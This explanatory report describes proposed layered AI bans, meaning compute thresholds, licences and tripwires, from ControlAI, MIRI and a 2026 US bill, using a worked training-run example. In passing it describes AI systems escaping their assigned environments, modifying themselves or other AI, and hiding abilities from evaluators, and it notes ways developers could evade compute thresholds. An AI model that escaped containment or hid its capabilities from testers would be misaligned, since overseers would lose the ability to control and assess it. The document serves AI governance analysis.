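# Layered AI bans that combine default prohibition, licensed exceptions and capability tripwires

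## What a layered AI ban consists of

A layered AI ban is a set of rules that sorts AI development by danger. It prohibits one class of work, requires a licence for a second and allows the rest without one. It also sets the conditions under which licensed work must stop. The prohibited class is the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Campaign groups and researchers have proposed most of the designs since 2024, and legislators in the United States and Britain introduced bills of the same kind in September 2026.

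Suppose a company wants to train a new general-purpose language model. It has 10,000 H100s, which are Nvidia processors made for AI work, and plans to run them for a little over three weeks. Its engineers expect the model to perform better than their last one but cannot predict at which tasks. On day twelve, they test the half-trained model and find that it can break into computer networks that the previous model could not.

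Under the most permissive rule, the company can train without asking permission unless someone shows that the model is dangerous. What happens on day twelve depends on whether the engineers ran the test, whether they tell the authorities, and whether the authorities can persuade a court that the result is alarming enough. Training continues during the dispute.

Under a licensing rule, a company must apply before it starts a training run. The application describes the run, its security and the tests the company will carry out, and the authority grants the licence if the application meets published conditions. One condition could be a test at the halfway point, with agreement beforehand on what result would stop the run.

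If the law forbids training runs of this size by default, the company can't start the run, let alone reach day twelve, unless it first persuades the authority to make an exception. The authority rejects any application that leaves doubt about whether an exception is justified. Without an exception, people avoid the danger but also lose the model and any good it might have done.

Layered regimes build on these rules and take their terms from them. A prohibition makes an activity unlawful. It can be absolute, as most proposals intend for ASI, or a default prohibition, which holds until someone shows that the activity may go ahead. A licensed exception is permission to do something otherwise illegal, which an authority grants in advance and with conditions. A compute cap makes an activity illegal above a set amount or speed of computation, whatever the model turns out to be like. A tripwire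 is a capability or behavior that the rules name in advance and that obliges the developer to stop or add safeguards if it appears. The test on day twelve could serve as a tripwire.

The last term, safety case, comes from older hazardous industries. It means a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a process in which the developer identifies hazards, models how they could lead to harm, and assesses the measures against them. The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it lacks a dangerous capability. For example, if tests show that the model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack, the developer can argue that it is safe in that respect. The company with the 10,000 chips could no longer make that argument from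 day twelve.

### Training, post-training and inference

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which determine how it responds to what people type. Training is the automatic process that adjusts them. In pre-training, the long first stage, the model learns general patterns from a very large body of data. Post-training then adjusts the model further, for instance by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning) or training it on selected examples (fine-tuning). Inference means running the finished model, whether to answer one question or to work for hours on a programming task.

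Rules on training control which models get made, and rules on inference control how people use the models that already exist. Controlling use is harder, so Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) focus mainly on training in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that once somebody has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm when run, governments also have to police its use, which takes more invasive measures.

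Post-training falls between the two. It can add abilities to a model already in circulation, often with much less computation than the original training. Scholefield and colleagues note that analysts disagree on whether a limit should count only pre-training or also post-training and inference. If it counts only pre-training, a company can stop pre-training just short of the limit and keep improving the model through post-training.

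### Counting the arithmetic

The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, where each operation is a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, measures the speed of the hardware. A compute cap can restrict either the total operations or the speed.

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice that on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but good enough for much AI training. Chips also spend time waiting for data. If they do useful work half the time (50% utilization), each H100 contributes 990 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and 16 of them together manage about 1.58 × 10^16. From there it is a matter of division:

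- 10^22 FLOP ÷ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days
- 10^24 FLOP ÷ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s ≈ 63 million seconds, or two years

Scher and colleagues use this calculation to choose the largest group of chips that could stay outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. Their owner could reach 10^22 FLOP in a week, but would need about two years to reach 10^24 at that rate. The draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full one, so switching to 8-bit arithmetic brings no advantage.

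The company with 10,000 chips passes 10^22 FLOP after 17 minutes and 10^24 after 28 hours, and has used about 2 × 10^25 by the end of its run.

### Why the proposals combine several rules

An AI ban needs a boundary that people can recognize before they reach it. A single clause forbidding superintelligence, which is close to what a widely signed public statement of October 2025 asked for, would give engineers at an AI company little to go on. Scher and colleagues define artificial superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could confirm by experiment that a system fits that description.

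Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to draw the line at capability, but they settled for compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before it is trained. A developer can calculate a training run's compute beforehand by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the number of days they will run. An inspector can check the result, since the chips are physical objects that come from a handful of manufacturers. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models. Scholefield and colleagues therefore treat a compute threshold as an "initial filter" for picking out the runs that deserve a closer look.

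A training-compute threshold is a coarse filter. The link between compute and capability is an observed regularity with no established law behind it, and proposed thresholds vary widely. Among the international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the threshold at which regulation begins runs from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25, and a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 used 10^26. Some of this spread reflects the different duties attached to each threshold, and the rest probably reflects ignorance about where danger starts. Any fixed threshold also becomes less reliable over time, because better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute. LawAI, a legal research institute, has warned that training-compute thresholds may become obsolete for this reason. It treats this as an example of "governance misspecification", in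 which a rule relies on a proxy for what matters and the proxy stops working.

A test examines the model itself, so it can catch a modest training run that produced a more capable model than anyone expected. But it happens only after some training, and it covers only the dangers that somebody thought to test for. Testing methods are also immature. Scholefield and colleagues report that changing a prompt's wording can considerably change a model's results. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that evaluators have no agreed methods for testing recursive self-improvement (AI that makes better AI), loss of control, or even skill in cyberattacks or in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A layered ban therefore pairs tests with a compute limit, which is a poorer measure but applies earlier.

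Another argument for layers is that they limit the economic damage of a ban. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour, who write for the campaign group ControlAI, distinguish ASI from its "precursors", the chips, techniques and existing AI systems needed to build it. Because precursors are already used in biology, software development and warfare, they want governments to prohibit ASI everywhere but to regulate and monitor the precursors. A ban broad enough to close every route to ASI would also shut down much of the AI industry, while a narrow one would let developers come very close to building ASI. The licensed middle layer is meant to avoid both outcomes.

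The layers can still fail together. A developer with a much more efficient algorithm could stay below the compute cap and produce a model with a dangerous ability that nobody had written a test for.

### Burden and standard of proof

The burden of proof is the duty to establish a claim, and the party that bears it loses when the evidence is missing or unclear. The test on day twelve might give a muddled result, for example, with the model getting into the network in only a few of many attempts, and only after hints from the testers. With the same experts and data, the run continues if the authority has to show danger but stops if the company has to show safety. Evidence about AI is unclear most of the time, so the choice of who bears the burden will often decide the outcome. The writers whom Scholefield and colleagues reviewed disagree about who should bear it.

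The standard of proof is how strong a party's evidence must be to meet its burden. Courts require stronger evidence in a murder trial than in a dispute over a debt. If reviewers think it 95% likely that the company's model could not help with a serious attack, that meets a standard of "more likely than not" but falls far short of one that allows only a one-in-ten-thousand chance that it could. Strict standards are currently hard to meet by any method. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, which said in 2024 that evaluations could not certify a system as safe. If a licensing law puts the burden on developers and sets the standard that high, no developer will get a licence, and the law is in effect a ban. With a low enough standard, the same law is little more than a register.

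### The proposals and their opponents in December 2026

Superintelligence, as defined here, does not yet exist, but commercial systems have come close to some of the proposed boundaries. OpenAI released its model Astra in September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that equals human reasoning, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Leahy and Alfour had already described Anthropic's model Claude Mythos as superhuman at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, and said that AI does most software development tasks.

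The US bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on September 23, 2026 contains nearly every layer. It would permanently ban ASI. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules in place, after which companies would need a charter to build or sell them (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The run on 10,000 chips would have to stop at once and might resume later under a charter.

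The bill's tripwire is less clear, because accounts differ on what happens to a model that trips it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Stan calls self-modification a warning sign to watch for. Sanders and Casar's own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Its British counterpart, which ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced, is also unlikely to pass. It is a private member's bill, and these very rarely become law, according to Pinsent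 Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

Three older proposals describe the layers in more detail. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024) aims to keep anyone from building ASI for 20 years. The group's later brief for American lawmakers, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, combines prohibited capabilities with licences, including one for training above 10^25 FLOP. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval above 10^22. The physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) gives example caps of 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP/s for running a system. The invented run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would be illegal under MIRI's draft, would need a licence from ControlAI's regulator, and would be a fiftieth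 of Aguirre's training cap.

Other authors would design the rules differently or do without a ban. Scholefield and colleagues want a treaty that allows large training runs under close oversight, with a power to pause them if the risks become unacceptable. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) favors rules for the developer as a whole, which might apply once its yearly spending on research or compute passes a set amount. Opponents of any standing ban point to its drawbacks, and some of them, including President Trump, see AI as a race that their country has to win. MIRI's authors concede that their agreement would give up beneficial AI capabilities and open some paths to authoritarian abuse, though they think fewer than the present course does.

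## ControlAI's four prohibitions and three licences

ControlAI, a non-profit that Andrea Miotti founded and runs, called for international limits on AI before it had a detailed plan. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) argued that voluntary promises from AI companies would not be enough and proposed, among other measures, a multinational consortium to oversee the most advanced AI and a worldwide cap on compute. A year later ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a global plan, and in 2025 it condensed the national part into short briefs that a single country could turn into law.

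### Twenty years without superintelligence

*A Narrow Path* assumes that AI could drive humanity extinct and asks what response would solve the problem for at least 20 years and leave the world stable, with countries acting together and none imposing the answer on the rest. It chooses measures to fit that assumption, so a reader who thinks extinction very unlikely will find them far out of proportion.

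The plan has three phases. In Phase 0 (Safety), countries immediately pass laws and set up institutions that should prevent anyone from developing ASI for 20 years. Phase 1 (Stability) adds international institutions, including a joint project called GUARD, so that the controls survive rivalry between states and attempts by rogue developers. In Phase 2 (Flourishing), scientists use the time to learn how to measure intelligence and engineer AI that is safe by design, though there is no guarantee that the science will be ready when the 20 years are up. The authors want transformative AI eventually, provided that humans control it.

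The briefs keep the rules of Phase 0 but leave out most of what surrounds them. They omit the 20-year term, so a law that followed them would last until a legislature changed it. They also deal with one country at a time. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, ControlAI's guide for campaigners, calls for individual countries to act first and build support for a treaty by example. ControlAI wrote one brief for Britain, one for the United States and a general one for any country with an AI safety institute. The rules are nearly the same in all three, but a few differences in wording matter.

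### The four prohibitions

The first prohibition covers superintelligent AI, which ControlAI defines here as a system that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. It would not cover a system that only equalled human intelligence. But in its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), submitted to the White House in March, ControlAI says that AI able to match people at every economically valuable task would already threaten national security and human survival. The ban on superintelligence therefore begins above the level ControlAI considers dangerous, and the other three prohibitions have to cover the systems in between.

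One of these concerns "unbounded" AI, meaning a system that has no safety case. The ControlAI brief for general use explains a safety case as a robust argument that the AI won't use certain capabilities of concern, and the developer has to supply it. The rule thus tolerates a model that knows how to break into computers if the developer can show that it will not do so. That is harder to show than plain inability, because a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently afterwards. Read literally, the rule covers every AI system down to a spam filter, though the safety case for a spam filter could be very short. (The ControlAI brief for American lawmakers contains a stray "not" that reverses the rule. The White House submission has it the right way round.)

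ControlAI also forbids "environmental breakout". An AI must not escape the environment its developer has assigned to it, or access outside systems or networks in ways the regulator considers unsafe by design. The regulator can forbid access even when the developer has authorized it, so it could ban an assistant that books travel through a customer's accounts.

The wording of this rule varies between briefs, and the difference could decide cases. The general brief says AI systems must not be *able* to escape, while ControlAI's briefs for Britain and America say only that they must not escape. A model that could escape its test environment but never had would be illegal under the general brief. Under the other two, it would break this rule only once it escaped, although its developer would still need a safety case.

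The last prohibition bars AI from building or upgrading other AI, especially systems "not directly written by humans". In the White House submission, ControlAI cites AI companies' public plans to hand their research to AI systems, and argues that no company or country would control what followed. Readers of *A Narrow Path* disputed from the start how much ordinary AI work this rule would stop.

### Why small models are not exempt

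All four prohibitions also apply to models too small to need a licence, because a compute threshold alone would miss some capable models. Leahy and Alfour cite figures from Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, on GPT-2, one of the company's early language models. Developing it may have cost around $43,000, and training an equivalent model now costs around $73, nearly 600 times less. Part of the saving comes from better chips, but if the compute needed for a given capability fell by the same factor, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take less than 2 × 10^22, and its developer would no longer need a training licence. A developer could also train several models below the threshold and merge them into a more capable one.

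In both cases the developer would still break the law if the resulting model had no safety case or went on to improve other AI systems. That would give the regulator grounds to act, but the regulator may not know that the model exists, because a developer who stays below the thresholds never applies for a licence. One reader of *A Narrow Path* thought this was the plan's main weakness, since supervising large data centers does little to stop people from discovering better algorithms.

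### One developer and three licences

Suppose the company with 10,000 H100s owns its data center. It would first need a compute licence, which ControlAI would require of cloud providers and data centers that operate above 10^17 FLOP/s. About 100 H100s reach that speed on 16-bit numbers, and about 50 on 8-bit numbers. ControlAI does not specify which precision applies, but the company is far above the threshold either way. The licence would require the company to track its hardware and, if it rents out chips, to verify its customers' identities.

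The training licence applies to any developer that aims to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The company's run would pass that figure on day twelve, but the company must apply before it starts because it plans to use 2 × 10^25. Its application must contain detailed plans for reducing risk, including a procedure for shutting down a system that turns out to be unacceptably dangerous. The general and British briefs tie these plans to commitments that governments and leading AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. In the American brief, the plans must instead suit the model's intended use.

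The compute licence and the training licence support each other. A data center just below 10^17 FLOP/s would take more than three years at full speed to reach 10^25 FLOP, so a developer who wants to finish sooner at a single site needs a licensed one. Ten owners who linked ten such data centers could get there in about four months. They would still need a training licence, but they might hope to go without one because nobody would be tracking the hardware in any of the ten buildings.

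On day twelve the company discovers that its half-trained model can break into computer networks. Under the general brief, that ability alone may make the model illegal. In Britain or America the company could argue that the model will never use the skill. Under all three briefs, a board of experts within the regulator can order a shutdown while the argument goes on.

If the company removes the ability, satisfies the regulator and finishes its run, it still needs an application licence to sell, for example, an assistant that summarizes patients' records for hospitals. Under the ControlAI brief for the United States, it declares what the assistant is for and which sector will use it. Approval is automatic if the application closely resembles one that already has a licence and the model's capabilities have not risen significantly. The company must still get whatever approvals the health sector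 requires. Under the general and British briefs, which are a little looser, approval is automatic for any application without a significant gain in capability.

A year later the company trains the assistant further, so that it can write and run software on a hospital's network. Because this increases the assistant's capabilities, the company can no longer count on automatic approval. The application licence therefore covers capabilities added after pre-training, which a limit on pre-training alone would miss. It also deals with a trick that ControlAI describes in a footnote, in which a company builds a dangerous general-purpose model but seeks approval for only one narrow use.

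If the regulator sets a low bar for what counts as a significant gain, every update to every product goes to a human reviewer. A model can become dangerous under a high bar through a series of small steps that are each approved automatically. ControlAI leaves it to the board that can also order shutdowns to define such thresholds.

### Penalties and later bills

Under the general ControlAI brief, a developer that breaks one of the four prohibitions can lose its licences, and the regulator can delete its AI systems and pursue it under criminal law. The British and American versions do not list these penalties, but they let the board order a shutdown. The 2024 plan was harsher and would have let regulators dissolve a company in extreme cases and auction its assets.

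A shutdown has to happen quickly, but penalties apply only after a company has failed to act. A reader of *A Narrow Path* pointed out that a company might hesitate to switch off a large system because doing so is expensive. The reader suggested giving the regulator control of the switch and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator used it unnecessarily. This would remove the company's reason to delay, but the regulator might also hesitate if it could lose a large lawsuit.

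ControlAI reports that it has drafted bills for Britain and the United States. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, describes bills in both countries and links them to growing fear that powerful systems will escape human control. The American bill from Sanders and Casar would at first halt all work above 10^25 FLOP, the threshold at which ControlAI would only require a licence. Its penalties are also more definite than ControlAI's. Stan reports that violators would face up to 20 years in prison.

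### Banning superintelligence but not data centers

In April 2026 ControlAI opposed calls in the United States to slow AI down by banning data center construction. Leahy and Alfour argue that such a ban would fail because companies that could not build at home would spend the money on better algorithms and run the models in their existing data centers. They could also build abroad, for example in the United Arab Emirates. Chinese companies would continue too, including Alibaba, which Leahy and Alfour say openly pursues superintelligence.

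They also object that the United States would be disarming alone. A country that gave up its chips and current AI systems would weaken itself in the hope that its rivals would follow. But they think a country should renounce superintelligence even if no other country does, because nobody could control it and the country would lose nothing it could have used.

Leahy and Alfour recommend conditional agreements to limit these precursors of superintelligence. The limits would bind a country only after a "critical mass" of others has joined, so no country has to go first and trust others to follow. Members would then respond to violations with escalating measures. They might impose export controls on a country that builds data centers above a certain level, or sanctions on one that automates too much of its economy or gives general-purpose AI a role in military command. Leahy and Alfour add that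 countries have a right to defend themselves against any state that pursues ASI.

This position is hard to reconcile with ControlAI's earlier advice. ControlAI lists automated AI research and hacking among the precursors that a country should prohibit immediately, without waiting for others. Leahy and Alfour write that a unilateral ban on any precursor would hurt America, although they mainly have compute and existing AI systems in mind. If the United States alone banned automated AI research, it would give up an advantage that China could keep. ControlAI could resolve the conflict by treating automated AI research as an attempt to build superintelligence, which would bring it under the prohibition that each country should adopt by itself, but this would place much of AI companies' daily work under an absolute ban.

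Conditional agreements also cause delay. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home while negotiating a treaty, and warns that the opportunity is closing. As algorithms improve and chips become smaller and more efficient, building superintelligence may within a few years take too few resources for anyone to monitor. Leahy and Alfour give no number for a critical mass, but a group without China would hardly qualify. If China held out for several years, the limits might come into force too late to work.

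### Regulators independent of politics

China's signature would not be enough either, because Phase 0 of ControlAI's plan relies on national agencies with adequate independence from political decision-making. Their officials would judge safety cases, revoke licences and shut down projects, including some that the government would want to continue.

China's one-party system does not offer agencies of that kind. Its regulators answer to the Party leadership and face pressure from local governments and politically backed companies. Attempts to regulate the power industry independently in the early 2000s ran into such pressure. In 2020 the authorities halted the stock-market listing of the payments company Ant Group days before trading was due to start, which many observers saw as a political decision. China tends to enforce its existing AI rules in campaigns that follow the leadership's priorities.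 An AI regulator in this position might begin by applying the treaty faithfully, then overlook an underreported training run, then accept a test in which a model had hidden its abilities. After enough of these concessions, a laboratory could come close to superintelligence with the regulator unaware or complicit.

ControlAI's brief for the United States does not assure the regulator's independence, because the President nominates its commissioners and chooses the chair. ControlAI tries to limit political control through staggered terms, Senate confirmation and a rule that neither party may hold more than half the seats plus one. It also suggests that the agency could be funded by fees from the companies it regulates, as the US Food and Drug Administration partly is. This would spare the agency yearly budget fights but give it a financial interest in the industry's health.

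One remedy is to ask China for competence, openness and outside checks instead of independence. China's civil nuclear industry already works somewhat like this. Its two main nuclear bodies sit inside Party-led ministries but work alongside inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, and by most accounts the arrangement has succeeded. An AI treaty could let each country place its regulator according to its own political system and have foreign inspectors check the results.

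The remedy suits some of ControlAI's rules better than others. Foreign inspectors could count the chips in a data center and work out whether a training run had passed 10^25 FLOP, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. But deciding whether a safety case is convincing, or whether an AI's access to outside networks is "unsafe by design", requires judgment, and a regulator under political pressure could decide either way without falsifying any data.

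## MIRI's draft agreement and its three bands of training

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues relies less on a regulator's judgment than ControlAI's rules do. Its main limits are on the amount of computation, which foreign inspectors can check. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector must also approve any sizeable training run before it starts, so neither country has to trust the other's regulator.

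The earliest version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, came out in September 2025 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency under a council of 15 states. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats, and the other ten would be elected.

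In November 2025 Scher and colleagues replaced this structure with a smaller one. Their Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and oversees a Coalition Technical Body (CTB) that does the daily work. They argue that these two countries matter most for AI, and that a council can adapt the rules faster if few states have to agree. The version they presented at a 2026 conference keeps the argument but omits the treaty text. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 goes through the fifteen articles in plain language.

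All these versions have the same training limits. The changes between September and November concern how a run gets approved, who can grant exemptions and which research is banned.

### The limits and the reasons for them

Under the draft, training requires approval starting at 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, and new models are banned starting at 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold. Further training of an existing model has a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP.

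| Size of the run | New model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval | Banned |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | Banned |

Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses but give a reason for each. Hobbyists would not cross the lower threshold by accident, since reaching it takes a week on chips worth half a million dollars. Models of that size have also appeared harmless so far. Better algorithms could make them dangerous, and the threshold would then have to come down.

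The ban starts slightly below the scale of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025 and took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. MIRI expected models below 10^24 FLOP to be safe with the algorithms of the time, and wanted a margin in case algorithms improved. That margin is thin by MIRI's own estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 with 10^24 FLOP by August 2026. After a little over four years, a training run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no approval, could achieve what takes 10^24 FLOP at the start. The limits therefore depend on the draft's restrictions on research, which are meant to stop algorithms from improving.

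The ban would still stop most of what leading AI companies do. According to MIRI, about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. A company could not legally repeat GPT-4's training run under the ban, whereas ControlAI's proposal would require a training licence only from 10^25 FLOP.

Companies could still run the models they already have, and the agreement would hold general-purpose AI at roughly the level it had reached when the agreement took effect. In this respect the draft is milder than the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. Scher and colleagues cite that treaty as a precedent for setting a limit below what already exists.

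### Retraining older models

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. They had released the parameters of many of these for anyone to download, so governments could no longer stop people from using those models. Scher and colleagues think governments could still prevent large modifications, which take a lot of computing power.

The 10^23 limit is mainly meant to restrict further training of models that predate the agreement. The draft treats any such training as post-training, whatever the developer calls it. Otherwise a company could take a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, add another 9 × 10^23, and stay in the middle band with a model far more capable than a new one trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP.

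The limit would rule out the further training that DeepSeek used to turn V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. MIRI puts V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP and R1 at 4 × 10^24. Both figures are rounded, but the difference is well above the limit of 10^23.

The post-training limit is easier to evade than the ban on large new models. The owner of 16 unmonitored H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only 73 days to reach 10^23. The limit also applies to each run separately, so the owner could divide the work into runs of just under a week, each below 10^22 FLOP and exempt from approval. The draft forbids using unmonitored chips for prohibited training, but it has no rule on whether several permitted runs on one model can add up to a prohibited one.

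### A run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP

The company with 10,000 H100s had planned a run 20 times larger than the ban allows. Suppose it now proposes a model of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, with 4.5 × 10^23 for pre-training and 5 × 10^22 for post-training. It has to train this model from scratch, because using the same amount of compute to improve last year's model would be five times the post-training limit.

Article IV, which contains the draft's training rules, requires the company's government to report the run to the CTB before it starts. The report includes all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Because the data may contain medical records or trade secrets, CTB staff examine it under supervision, on a system that logs what they look at and protects against copying. The CTB can refuse the run if its staff don't get enough access. It also approves in advance a set of small changes that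 the company may make during training, and the company reports each change when it makes it.

Inspectors then compare the code with the AI Technique Whitelist, the CTB's list of permitted methods. The list includes methods for designing the model, adjusting its parameters, preparing data and dividing work among chips. If the company's engineers invent a better method, they cannot use it until the CTB adds it to the list.

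The September draft had no whitelist. Without one, a much more efficient method could make a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP as productive as a far larger one. Scher and colleagues also want the whitelist to expose illegal research, since an unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence of it.

The whitelist may also have to address training data written by older models. The company could have an existing model, trained with 10^25 FLOP, write examples for the new one to learn from. The draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, so read literally, the computation used to write those examples does not count as training. But the draft includes data generation among AI methods, and the CTB could leave this method of producing examples off the whitelist.

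Next, the company needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site at its data center. Either country's inspectors can refuse or demand changes. Article IV sets no deadline for them and, apart from the whitelist and access to data, no criteria. An inspector from either country could therefore block a product from the other country's companies for commercial reasons. Fear of retaliation might restrain both countries, or they might start blocking each other's products in response.

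The largest change since September is that, in the November version, a run cannot go ahead if the agency does not respond. Under *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a run could go ahead if the agency had not responded within 30 days. The agency could extend that period as often as it liked, but the company's government could appeal against excessive delay. The commentary described the middle band as one in which developers had to report their runs but did not need approval.

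During training, the CTB may monitor the run and ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the building. But the CTB shares what it learns about declared runs with both the American and the Chinese government, so a rival government will know something about the company's work. The September agency would have kept such information to itself unless it found a violation.

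If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the CTB can pause the run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe to continue. This power is more flexible than a tripwire because nobody has to name the capability in advance. The CTB could therefore respond to a surprise, such as the discovery that a half-trained model can break into computer networks, but the company cannot know beforehand which results will stop its run.

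The order may also come too late, because the run would take only 14 hours on all 10,000 chips. The inspectors can demand changes when they approve the run, so they could require the company to stop at set points for tests, or to use only 500 chips, which would stretch the run to nearly twelve days.

The CTB can test the finished model under Article XIII. Its officials might look for dangerous skills in particular fields, check for unexpected behavior, and examine the training data for signs that the company was preparing the model to automate AI research. They run the tests at the CTB's own facilities or in a monitored data center. Governments may receive a summary of the results, but not access to another country's model.

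The stated purpose of these tests is to find out whether the limits need to change. If the company's model matched one that took 10^25 FLOP to train two years earlier, the CTB would know that algorithms had improved despite the restrictions on research, and it could propose lower thresholds. It can also watch for new prompting methods that make an old model perform much better, which a limit on training would not cover.

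### Exemptions from the ban

The draft's definition of a training run covers almost any process that adjusts an AI's parameters, so the limits apply to software that steers cars or reads X-rays as well as to chatbots. To avoid blocking useful work, Scher and colleagues let the CTB grant carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe.

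In the middle band, a carve-out can create a presumption that the CTB will approve a run. Carve-outs can also permit runs above 10^24 FLOP under CTB oversight, and the draft sets no upper limit on their size. The ban on large training runs is therefore a default prohibition with licensed exceptions, unlike the ban on developing superintelligence, which has no exceptions.

It may be hard to tell which models deserve an exemption. Suppose the company wants to spend 3 × 10^24 FLOP on a language model that will summarize patients' records. The purpose is medical, but a language model that large would probably also be good at programming and many other tasks. MIRI says the exemptions are for specialized runs with narrow purposes, which suggests the company should be turned down. But the treaty clause contains no test for separating a narrow model from a general one, so the Director-General has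 to judge.

The September draft required a two-thirds vote of the council for each exemption, or ten votes if all 15 members took part. The November version requires no majority, but either the United States or China can veto an exemption.

### Keeping the limits effective

The training limits would be easy to evade if companies could hide their chips. Member countries therefore have 120 days to place every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in declared facilities and register it with the CTB. They update the register every 90 days, and monitors check that the chips are not doing prohibited training. Three standard servers in the same building, with eight H100s each, would have to be registered. Scher and colleagues expect that groups of fewer than 100 chips may be quite hard to find, so a much lower limit would be hard to enforce. Yet 16 H100s is already twice the amount that *If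 Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls clearly safe.

Registration does not stop anyone from discovering a better algorithm, which may take only a few people. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another such jump could leave the limits far too high before anyone had time to lower them. Approaches to AI other than deep learning, the current method, might also need much less computation.

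Article VIII of the draft agreement restricts research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites or keep it under the thresholds, better methods of making AI chips, and faster or more efficient chip designs. Research on particular applications, including drug discovery, climate modeling and robots for specific tasks, remains unrestricted provided that it does not advance AI's general abilities.

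A division of the CTB sorts restricted research into two classes, Controlled and Banned. Member countries must monitor Controlled research and open it to the division's review. They must prevent Banned research, and nobody may fund, teach, host or publish it. The draft does not assign the four kinds of research to these classes, so a chip designer reading the agreement at signing could not tell whether their work would be Controlled or Banned.

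The September draft was broader, covering any improvement in the methods behind leading models that would raise their capabilities or efficiency, and all AI research outside machine learning. The November text restricts a new training method only if it would "significantly" raise capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the compute required. According to the commentary on the same article, however, the ban would need to cover all research that might make training more efficient.

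This difference could decide whether the limits last, because steady progress consists largely of small improvements. If researchers found one method a month that cut the compute needed by 10%, the requirement would fall to 28% of its original level in a year. That is faster than the threefold yearly improvement that the restrictions are supposed to stop. The division could respond by widening its definitions, but ordinary engineering would then count as restricted research.

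A ban on teaching and publishing also raises questions about free speech. Scher and colleagues cite an American precedent, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen, unless the government decides otherwise. The US Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional. It might have done so in 1979, when the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb but then dropped the case.

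AI knowledge is also much more widespread than nuclear secrets were in 1946. MIRI estimates that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that the main AI conferences draw about 70,000 people. It thinks only a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work, which would make the ban easier to enforce. But the ban would still restrict what tens of thousands of others may study.

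### Why the authors would stop so early

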